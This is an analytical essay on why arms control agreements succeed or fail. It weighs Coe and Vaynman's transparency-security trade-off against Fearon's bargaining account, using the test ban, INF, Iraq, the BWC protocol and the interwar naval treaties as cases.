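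The required detection probability rises when a state can arm faster or gain more by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter much less under the limit. Some weapons are also easier for A to see without help. Warships are large and look different from civilian ships, so a closed deal to limit them should be easier to reach than one on cyber weapons with a similar effect.

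### Why fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation

Coe and Vaynman think that A's fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements fail when unilateral monitoring is too weak. Unlike its resolve, a state's compliance with an arms limit is not hard to prove. B could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and it would want to, because it is better off with a deal than without one. Anyone who says that verification prevented an agreement still has to explain why the inspected side did not provide this access.

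They show that if openness doesn't affect either side's prospects in a conflict, some level of monitoring will always support a deal, however much B would gain by cheating, and the monitoring never needs to be perfect. Even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, they argue, a deal with perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off militarily than no deal, because B's arming would be just as visible and A's response just as slow without one. The deal would still save both sides the cost of arming.

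The result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that periods are short, so that B's investment in any one period is unlikely to succeed. In the numerical example, the chance of success is 10 percent, and detection doesn't help A until the next period. If conflict would destroy only 0.2 of the total value, even certain detection would not deter B, since the condition then requires a surplus of at least 0.29. A might prefer to strike before B has any chance to arm. Full access therefore solves the verification problem only if inspectors can find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. If a state could finish a weapon between two inspections, fear of cheating might still be enough to explain why cooperation fails.

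The puzzle remains for slower programmes. Coe and Vaynman resolve it with the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance may also weaken the inspected side by revealing its secrets.

### When access helps an attacker

An open deal, one with cooperative monitoring, must satisfy two conditions. The first is the condition for a closed deal, with τ_o in place of τ_c. The values of S and G may also change, because A can now punish B while A has an advantage from the inspectors' information.

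The second condition concerns security. Write W_o for A's value from a conflict while B is open, W_n for B's value once it has armed, and V_c for B's value without a deal if it hasn't. When openness makes conflict more attractive to A than having no deal, the condition, slightly rearranged, is

**W_o + [λW_n + (1 − λ)V_c − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

A must get at least W_o from the deal, or it will use what it has learned and attack. B must get at least the amount in brackets, or it will expel the inspectors and start arming. If the two amounts add up to more than the disputed issues are worth, no deal can satisfy both states. A side payment cannot help, because any amount that makes B more willing to let the inspectors stay makes A more willing to attack.

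In the example with a surplus of 1, the amount in brackets is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.11, or about 1.29. A's value from conflict can therefore be at most 8.71. It starts at 8, so inspections must not raise it by more than 0.71.

To see how the two conditions interact, suppose that A can detect an investment with probability 0.1 on its own, well short of the 0.21 it needs. B can raise the probability by opening up, but each extra 10 percentage points shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A:

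| Value shifted to A by each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is an open deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.46 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | no |

In the first row, inspections become informative enough to deter cheating before they become dangerous. In the second, B would have to reveal so much to deter cheating that A could no longer be trusted to keep the deal. Inspections also need to be more informative in the second row, because greater exposure worsens B's position if A catches it and so increases what B would gain by arming successfully. These numbers are only illustrative, since no one could measure the trade-off this precisely in a real case.

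The trade-off is a commitment problem for the monitoring state, A. It would like to promise to use the inspectors' findings only to check compliance, but it cannot make that promise credible. On this account, verification fails because B limits access to keep A from using the findings for other purposes, which leaves A uncertain about B's arming.

How much a country must reveal to show that it is complying depends partly on what the agreement limits. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for nuclear weapons, at reactors, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants. There are usually few of these facilities, and they are large and work slowly. If the agreement allowed production but banned turning the material into weapons, inspectors might have to visit many military bases, because that work is quick and easy to disguise as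 conventional explosives testing. Inspections for the second ban would reveal much more for the same chance of catching a violation.

The danger of admitting inspectors also depends on the state. If civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on the country's economy and armed forces, inspectors checking compliance will learn little else that is new. A government whose army runs the sites and also protects the regime has more to hide, such as corruption, dissent among officers or the poor condition of its other weapons. This suggests that the states whose compliance others most want to check will often find inspection most dangerous.

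Coe and Vaynman predict that states will make closed deals when they can monitor compliance well enough on their own, open deals when they need inspections that are safe for the inspected side, and no deal when the inspections they need are too dangerous for that side. They test these predictions on Iraq's weapons programmes, interwar rivalry and the Cold War.

Earlier writers recognised that fear of spying complicated talks on verification, but many thought domestic politics was the bigger obstacle. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block agreements only because the trade-off typically leads each side to refuse inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. This seems too strong. A politician may oppose an agreement because it limits a weapon built in his district, and better inspections would not change his mind.

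### How technology affects the trade-off

Whether inspection is dangerous depends a good deal on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this for technologies with both military and civilian uses, as almost all have. It argues that dual use does not by itself prevent agreement, since every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian value. Two more specific properties matter.

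The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. When military and civilian versions look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspection to detect a violation.

The second property is integration, which is how widely and deeply a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Higher integration makes each inspection riskier. Ships have many uses, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships may also learn about other vessels. Long-range rockets have low integration because they do little besides carry warheads and launch things into space.

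In terms of the numerical example, low distinguishability reduces what A can detect on its own or with a given amount of access, and high integration increases what B loses from that access. The two properties give four combinations:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | few obstacles, as with long-range ballistic missiles | inspection is risky, but states need less of it, as with warships and aircraft |
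| **Hard to distinguish** | states need intrusive inspection but can often accept it, as with nuclear technology | both obstacles are severe, as with drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". In their case studies of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era, states had reached agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone. In the two mixed cases, states had often got around the single obstacle they faced. For example, international inspectors visit nuclear sites, while agreements on ships and aircraft have relied on national intelligence or on inspections with limited access.

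The study covers a whole population of technologies instead of a few famous treaties, which reduces the selection effect. But the measurements are qualitative, and a researcher who knows that a treaty exists may be inclined to judge the technology it covers easier to distinguish. The treaty may also have made the technology easier to distinguish, for example by restricting where states can put a weapon. When there is no agreement, the reason is unclear, because states may have wanted to keep a useful new weapon whether or not they could verify a limit on it. Vaynman and Volpe present technology as one influence among many, and the evidence supports that claim better than it would a prediction about any single technology.

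### What the models assume

Coe and Vaynman call the need for monitoring that is transparent but not too revealing the main impediment to arms control. Fearon thinks that disputes over terms are often the larger obstacle. Much of this disagreement is already present in what their models assume:

| | Fearon | Coe and Vaynman |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible terms** | two fixed deals in the main versions | any division of the disputed issues |
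| **Who makes offers** | neither side controls the offers; each can hold out | the monitoring state |
| **Private information** | each side's cost of having no deal, in the second version | whether the arming state has invested |
| **Detection** | certain, after a fixed lag | uncertain, but more likely with more access |
| **Military effect of inspection** | none | may help the monitoring state |

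In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states know every payoff, so neither can bluff about the least it would accept. The monitoring state makes all the offers, and the other state can accept or face conflict. These assumptions remove most of the bargaining problem. The states may still fail to cooperate because no deal would hold, but the model rules out failure caused by each state holding out for a different deal. It therefore cannot show that verification matters more than distribution.

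In their appendix, they acknowledge that many deals may be possible, with different offers from A, but they set this aside because they ask only whether any deal exists. The numerical example suggests that the omission could matter. In the closed deal that needs a detection probability of about 0.21, the only division that works at exactly that probability gives 2 to B and 8 to A. If detection were certain and revealed nothing else, B could get anything from 1.29 to 2. Better monitoring would therefore leave the states 0.71 to bargain over. In the model, A settles this by making the offers. If both sides made offers and had private information, they might bargain for years, as they do in Fearon's model.

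Fearon leaves out an equally important question, which is why states have not shortened the detection lag. His model treats the lag as fixed, even though his states could shorten it without exposing themselves. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that most verification problems would disappear if inspection were harmless and could reveal cheating in time. If they are right, Fearon's model makes disputes over terms seem more important than they are, because it excludes the main reason for refusing inspection.

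Neither model allows a state to misrepresent how dangerous inspection would be, although Urpelainen's argument suggests that states might do so. If other governments offered compensation or easier terms to states with many secrets, a state with few would have a reason to claim to have many. Those governments could not easily check the claim, because doing so would require the access in dispute. A state's public objections to inspection are therefore weak evidence that the trade-off is severe. Private records in which officials worry about what inspectors might learn are better evidence.

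## Arms control talks that stalled over inspection

Private letters, minutes and recordings show what officials feared, but they don't settle why talks failed. Even among colleagues, an official may exaggerate a danger to win an argument, and an objection to inspection may be a pretext. Gleason (2024) studied past attempts to limit weapons in space and found that verification was often blamed for stalling the talks when political and strategic problems had done more to stall them. Historians can also read far more of what American officials said to each other than of what Soviet officials said. And archives can't show what a government would have done if inspection had been harmless.

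To judge whether inspection was the main obstacle in a negotiation, it helps to look for admissions that weakened officials' own case, such as that a demand was negotiable, and to ask what officials did once monitoring became easier or safer. The four cases below offer some evidence of this sort. They cannot show how often inspection is the main obstacle to arms control, because governments quarrelled over inspection in all of them.

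### The nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to trace the attempt to ban testing altogether. In the summer of 1958, scientific experts met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The three powers stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating.

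Underground tests were the main difficulty. A small explosion and a small earthquake can produce similar shocks, so a seismograph record may not show which one occurred. Inspectors could look for evidence at the site, but only if the host government let them in.

In January 1959 American officials announced that data from their latest underground tests suggested a test ban would be much harder to verify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet negotiators called this a diversion, and they were right to challenge the numbers. An Air Force office had considerably overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that no one found the mistake for several years.

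Opponents of a ban also argued that a cheater could muffle an explosion. This technique, called cavity decoupling, was real, as Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal. How useful the technique would be to a cheater depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and wanted to keep testing, argued that concealment was possible, but Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed.

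The Soviet government feared spying. At first it demanded what amounted to a veto over each inspection and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the control posts. According to a study by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Soviets considered inspection without disarmament tantamount to espionage. The suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford report that American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society, and that President Eisenhower wanted "qualified observers" inside the country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His fear closely fits the transparency-security trade-off, although he described it later and his account may not reflect what he thought at the time.

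In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the parties agree in advance on a number of visits, so that nobody would need to vote on each one. This avoided the veto but gave the two sides a number to bargain over. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. They left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension for their leaders to settle, possibly at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the leaders lost the chance to settle these questions. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and two months later it rejected on-site inspection altogether.

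#### Three inspections or seven

American officials discussed 100 inspections a year in June 1959, and John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that even this would be quite enough. By the early 1960s their usual figure was 20. Dean (1963), who had led the American delegation, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that it arrived at such numbers by seeking one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists claimed that there were no more than 60 of these events a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so the delegation would ask for up to 20.

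Research on detection allowed Dean to lower the American demand to between eight and ten inspections a year when he met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in New York in November 1962. Kuznetsov read a memorandum in which Khrushchev offered two or three, but Dean could not tell whether inspectors would come by right or only by invitation. Dean also argued that three inspections would in practice be fewer, because the United States would never want to use its last one and have none left for the rest of the year.

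Khrushchev formally accepted the principle of inspection that December and offered two or three visits a year. He seems to have believed that he was matching an American offer. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that there had been a misunderstanding and that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. A Soviet official named Zhukov later insisted that Khrushchev had expected three to satisfy Washington, and claimed that an American scientist, Wiesner, had told him two or three would be enough. This third-hand claim appears in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. If Khrushchev did believe that two or three would be enough, the later American figures would have looked to him like a retreat from a number already agreed.

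By April 1963 the American and British governments were asking for seven inspections, and Khrushchev was still offering three. In a joint letter reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told him that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve."

Seven inspections would have deterred cheating better than three, but neither number marked a technical threshold. Suppose that a country secretly carries out five tests in a year, that all five are among the unidentified events, and that inspectors choose which events to visit at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the five sites is then:

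| Inspections a year | 60 unidentified events | 100 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 14% |
| 7 | 47% | 31% |
| one for every five events (12 or 20) | 69% | 68% |

Going from three inspections to seven roughly doubles the chance of catching a cheater. Real inspectors would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious events, and worse if they visited the right place and found nothing. Seismology can't determine whether a 47 percent chance is enough, because that depends on how much a cheater would gain from five tests and how much it would lose if caught.

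#### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argued that judging whether another state is cooperating is itself a political problem. Daley summarises Gallagher's history of nuclear verification as showing that monitoring capability does not by itself determine what counts as adequate. Instruments have measurable limits and evasion has drawbacks, so technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable judgements about adequacy. Political leaders then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls collecting information "monitoring" and the political judgement about compliance "verification", though he uses the two words interchangeably in the paper.

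The American documents support Gallagher. In March 1959 the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, said that Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. McCone worried that this was a new idea, while other officials, looking at the same seismic evidence, replied that the government had never expected perfection. Kennedy's advisers also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. The official standard could also change with the administration. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced the 1970s requirement of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection more.

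The dispute over three or seven inspections was therefore partly haggling. Kennedy could have accepted fewer than seven, and five would have been an obvious compromise. But the two sides had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspectors to earthquake zones, while Kennedy pointed out that an unexplained shock would be most suspicious where earthquakes were rare. Kennedy offered precautions against spying on the way to a site, provided that inspectors could confirm where they were and examine the area freely. Khrushchev also wanted to fix the number first, expecting the procedures to follow easily, but Kennedy and Macmillan thought they could not settle the number until they knew most of the procedures. Neutral countries suggested a quota covering several years, which would have let inspectors make more visits in a suspicious year and fewer in a quiet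 one.

Khrushchev never offered more than three inspections a year. He told Kennedy in January 1963 that he considered inspection unnecessary and had offered it only to reach agreement. When the British and American envoys met him in Moscow on 15 July, he withdrew the offer, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He seems to have objected more to having inspectors at all than to the number of inspections, although by then he was also ready to settle for a more limited treaty.

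A verification problem most plausibly created the dispute over terms. If seismographs could have identified every underground test, nobody would have needed an inspection quota. Because they could not, each extra visit reduced the American risk of missing a test but increased the Soviet risk of exposure, and the governments had to decide how much of each risk to accept.

#### The treaty without underground tests

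The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where they were willing to rely on monitoring from outside each other's territory. It left out underground tests, for which the United States and Britain had insisted on inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict this division.

The dispute over verification explains why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests better than it explains the treaty's timing. The American government had proposed a limited ban like this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, describes it as the alternative the Western powers had long favoured. Since a limited ban needed no inspectors, the argument over inspection cannot by itself account for the four-year delay.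 Burr and Montford's narrative suggests other reasons for Khrushchev's change of position, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet quarrel with China, secret correspondence between the leaders and a conciliatory speech Kennedy gave in June.

A more sceptical interpretation is that many people who demanded strict inspection did not want a comprehensive ban on any terms. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear weapons only by testing energetically in all environments. They accepted the limited treaty after the White House agreed to their conditions on continued testing and better national monitoring. Their opposition alone could have defeated a comprehensive treaty in the Senate. Gallagher gives two reasons why talks on verification fail. The first is this kind of obstruction, in which opponents of arms control make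 the real difficulties worse to block agreement. The second is that the superpowers treated verification as a contest, which increased the pressure to cheat or spy.

Inspection was a real difficulty, but officials also thought about who would be blamed if the talks failed. In January 1959 Eisenhower agreed that if the talks had to break down, it should be over the control system. When McCone proposed letting underground tests continue for the time being, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles objected that the Soviets could then walk out and leave the United States looking responsible. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists this contest for public opinion, technical uncertainty, and domestic pressure to resume testing as persistent problems in the talks.

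Later events strengthen the sceptical case. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later nuclear testing negotiations, concluded that adequate verification was feasible and that opponents had presented ordinary uncertainties as fatal flaws. It blamed the attitude of several American administrations. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a comprehensive ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. By 2003, when Burr and Montford wrote, monitors were very likely to detect any test above one kiloton, yet the United States had still not ratified the comprehensive treaty it signed in 1996. Better monitoring did not remove the obstacle for these later governments, but this is weaker evidence about 1963, when seismologists could identify much less and the president wanted a ban.

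### The INF Treaty, 1980 to 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. INF missiles were smaller, and their launchers could move at night and escape detection. As Coe and Vaynman recount, each government therefore needed inspectors to confirm that the other had destroyed its missiles and was not making more.

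In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the American side proposed inspections at any time and place, with almost unrestricted access to missile facilities. The Soviet government refused because it thought the visits would reveal the strengths and weaknesses of its other weapons. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

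These American objections are strong evidence that the danger was real, because they undercut the government's own demand. They also make it doubtful that the demand was a careful estimate of how much access the United States needed, since a government can safely ask for unlimited inspection while it expects the other side to refuse.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed narrower inspections, with access to only one missile production facility, and devised a sensor to check what left it. The sensor could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made in the same place. Inspectors free to walk around the factory would have learned those details too. The arrangement thus provided much of the information needed to judge compliance while exposing far fewer secrets. American officials had also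 changed their view of how much verification was enough, and accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

Soviet policy changed at the same time, as Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and his government began to make serious proposals for on-site inspection. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo accounts in which the political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly affect the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgement that the trade-off between transparency and security was mild. Gorbachev may also have overruled the generals because he wanted better relations and lower military spending. The two accounts are hard to separate, because a leader who wants a treaty has reason to decide that its risks are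 small.

The first round had also stalled over terms. The Soviet side wanted British and French missiles to count towards the Western total, and its delegates walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. Better sensors would not have resolved either dispute. Gorbachev later dropped the demand about British and French missiles and agreed to destroy many more missiles than the United States did. These concessions probably mattered more than Coe and Vaynman's account suggests.

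Still, changed Soviet policy cannot be the whole explanation. Even a Soviet leader willing to admit inspectors everywhere would have faced an American refusal to admit Soviet inspectors on the same conditions. Coe and Vaynman also report that arguments over inspection delayed the treaty in its final stages, after the two sides had settled which missiles to eliminate and how many. Gorbachev's policies made it possible to agree on terms, and the narrower inspections let both governments check compliance in a way they could tolerate.

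### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and created an inspection body, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Iraq repeatedly obstructed visits to sensitive sites. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Investigators then found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

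The suspicion was partly reasonable. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Outsiders discovered the concealed work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American intelligence agencies could therefore attribute a lack of evidence to skilful concealment. Coe and Vaynman note that when the agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, they relied almost entirely on presumption.

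Iraq also had reason to obstruct inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide, because inspections could endanger Saddam. The United States was running a covert campaign to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, where he lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question staff of the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and organising Saddam's personal protection. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

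Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, give particular weight to captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. In the recordings, senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. The officials were talking to each other, so they had little reason to maintain a cover story.

The United States mistakenly treated refusal as something only a guilty government would do. Suppose officials start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has weapons. They believe Iraq would block inspectors from its palaces 95 percent of the time if it had weapons, but only 20 percent of the time if it had none. A refusal then raises their estimate from 50 to 83 percent. If an Iraq without weapons would refuse 90 percent of the time because it feared a coup, the same refusal should raise the estimate only to about 51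 percent. Some American analysts did suggest that Iraq might be protecting the regime, but most senior officials did not interpret its behaviour that way.

After the war, investigators offered another explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran or enemies at home to think he might still have the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, and the recordings support their view. But Saddam could have kept inspectors out for his own safety and also welcomed the uncertainty this created in Tehran.

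Coe and Vaynman also claim that Iraq would have accepted complete access if inspection had not endangered the regime, and that this would have prevented the war. That is harder to accept, because Iraq hoped to restart its programmes and so had another reason to resist permanent monitoring. The American government may also have been unwilling to accept any agreement that left Saddam in power, even if he disarmed. Iraq readmitted UN inspectors in November 2002 and let them enter presidential sites, but the invasion began less than four months later. A decade of obstruction may have made any later cooperation look like a trick. Even so, the case gives clearer evidence of why Iraq resisted inspection than of whether full inspection would have prevented a war.

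### The Biological Weapons Convention protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no standing system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Chayes explains that Cold War governments knew remote technology could not verify the absence of biological or chemical weapons, and that East and West could not agree to on-site inspection. An anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 remained unexplained until political relations improved and information became easier to obtain.

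During the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. American officials complained that the measures would not catch a determined cheater and would expose commercial secrets and work on defences against biological attack.

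Both complaints can be true of biological facilities. Daley, citing Vaynman and Volpe, gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand in a plant full of valuable processes unrelated to weapons. A short visit might reveal little about what the fermenter had made the month before. On a longer visit, with access to records and samples, inspectors would learn more about compliance but also about the company's products. Nobody had an equivalent of the INF sensor that could show whether a plant was making weapons without revealing its other work.

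Biodefence work raised a similar difficulty. The convention allows states to keep small quantities of dangerous agents for protective purposes, such as testing vaccines, so inspectors cannot establish a violation just by finding an agent in a laboratory. They have to judge what it is for, and the records that would help them might also reveal which agents the country cannot yet defend itself against. The disputes over commercial confidentiality and biodefence were thus largely about the harm that verification could do.

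The dispute over export controls, by contrast, was a distribution problem. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen the restrictions that mostly Western suppliers placed on biological equipment and materials, while the suppliers wanted to keep them. Loosening the restrictions would give one group access to technology and deprive the other of a means of controlling its spread. Suppliers who trusted inspection might have felt less need for export controls, but even with complete trust in the inspectors, the two groups could still have disagreed about who should have the technology.

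Daley attributes the failure partly to these ordinary political disputes and thinks the nature of the technology made them harder to resolve. That seems fair, but it does not establish which obstacle was decisive. The American administration that publicly raised the objections was sceptical of arms treaties in general. In December 2001 it announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, complaining mainly that the treaty prevented the United States from building missile defences. It might have rejected a biological weapons protocol even with much better inspections. A government more favourable to the protocol would still have had to persuade companies and defence laboratories to admit inspectors who might be unable to tell whether anyone was cheating.

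## Arms control talks that stalled over terms

The naval powers of the 1920s argued about the ratio of their fleet sizes. They had much less reason to argue about inspectors than the test ban negotiators did, because a battleship took years to build and was nearly impossible to hide. Governments could follow construction in each other's shipyards without permission.

### Navies between the wars

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, five countries agreed to limit capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and settled for 60. In exchange, as Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet sent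 against Japan would have had no strong base nearby, so Japan's smaller fleet would still have had the advantage close to home. This side payment was probably worth more to Japan than money, because it helped preserve a regional balance that the unequal ratio might otherwise have upset.

American codebreakers shortened the argument by reading telegrams in which Tokyo authorised its delegates to fall back to 60 percent. The American delegation therefore knew Japan's bottom line and could hold firm. Espionage helped settle a dispute over terms in this case, although writers on arms control usually discuss it as a way to catch cheats.

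The treaty made no provision for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman classify it as a closed deal, which relied on spies and press reports. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships and the size of their guns. It accepted that a navy might conceal a little extra tonnage, but expected to notice a large excess. The Admiralty was somewhat overconfident. Maurer notes that Germany and Japan both cheated on their naval commitments, and when Japan built the battleship *Yamato* after the limits had lapsed, American analysts long believed its 18-inch guns were 16-inch. Ships were easier to count than to measure, but hidden tonnage was not why the treaties collapsed.

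The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could build. In 1927 Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva to close this gap. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect trade routes across its empire. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted large cruisers with a long range. It proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers for each of the two largest navies. Even at 6,000 tons each, Britain's 70 cruisers would have come to 420,000 tons. Both governments accepted parity but disagreed about how to measure it, and the conference ended after six weeks without an agreement.

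The Geneva talks are about as clear a case of a distribution problem as arms control offers, since better monitoring would not have changed what either navy wanted. They also fit Fearon's model, in which states hold out longer when delay does them little harm. War between Britain and the United States was very unlikely, so neither lost much by leaving without a treaty.

In February 1929 the American Congress authorised 15 large cruisers, so Britain could expect an expensive race if talks failed again. New leaders in both countries also wanted a settlement, and Britain cut its stated requirement from 70 cruisers to 50. The London treaty of 1930 allowed the United States 18 large cruisers to Britain's 15, while Britain got 192,200 tons of smaller cruisers to America's 143,500. Each navy was thus allowed more than the other of the type it valued most. The treaty was a compromise between the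 two original positions, an outcome that the simplest version of Fearon's model rules out. France and Italy stayed outside the cruiser limits because they could not agree on a ratio between themselves.

Japan was allowed 12 large cruisers, about 60 percent of the American tonnage, and many of its naval officers thought this too few. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of another conference in January 1936, after Britain and the United States refused it an equal ceiling. Japan had cheated while it was a member, but a government that mainly wanted to gain from secret cheating would have had good reason to stay. Its open departure looks more like an attempt to escape an unfavourable ratio. Coe and Vaynman attribute the German and Japanese withdrawals to political change in those countries. That seems right, but it shows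 a limit of their theory, which predicts what states can verify but not how long they will remain satisfied with their share.

### Armies and air forces

Between the wars, governments also discussed limits on land and air forces but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman argue that these talks failed where naval talks succeeded because armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly by calling up men it had already trained. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, and foreign observers could not easily tell the two industries apart.

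Inspectors could have helped, since Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that this had worked. But Britain resisted similar inspection of its own forces. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought the shortage was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know about it. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard." American officials worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

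This is good evidence that British leaders feared exposure, but the danger differs somewhat from the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, where inspection helps a rival to attack. Britain had promised to defend France against Germany under the Locarno treaty of 1925. Its leaders particularly worried that inspection would show France that this promise was worth very little, which would threaten the alliance.

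France and Germany also disagreed over terms. Coe and Vaynman write that France wanted inspectors to be sure of Germany's continued military inferiority. Germany did not accept that inferiority and demanded equal rights at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, while France wanted firmer guarantees of its security before giving up its lead. Germany left the conference in October 1933, under Hitler. Perfect inspection would have reassured France about compliance, but it would not have given the two governments a ratio of forces they could both accept. The comparison between ships and armies therefore shows that easy monitoring helped agreement, but not that hard monitoring alone prevented it.

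### The arms race of the 1950s as a holdout

Washington and Moscow had no easy way to monitor each other in the 1950s, so easy monitoring cannot explain any of their arguments in that decade. The Soviet government refused on-site inspection, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations both said that without it they could not enforce an agreement. Khrushchev later told the American envoy Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese, whatever anyone promises. Fearon cites the remark to show that the Soviet refusal of inspections came from a commitment problem.

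Fearon nevertheless thinks a dispute over terms was the larger obstacle. His most striking evidence is a June 1955 memo by Dulles, then secretary of state. Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that America's greater potential gave it "maximum bargaining power and this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished." Fearon reads this as a war of attrition in which Dulles expected the Soviet side to concede first.

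Dulles took a similar view of monitoring. At a summit in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would let each superpower photograph the other's territory from the air. According to Fearon, Dulles supported the idea because it would divert public and allied pressure for disarmament while the United States continued an arms race it was winning, not because he hoped aerial photographs would make deeper agreements possible.

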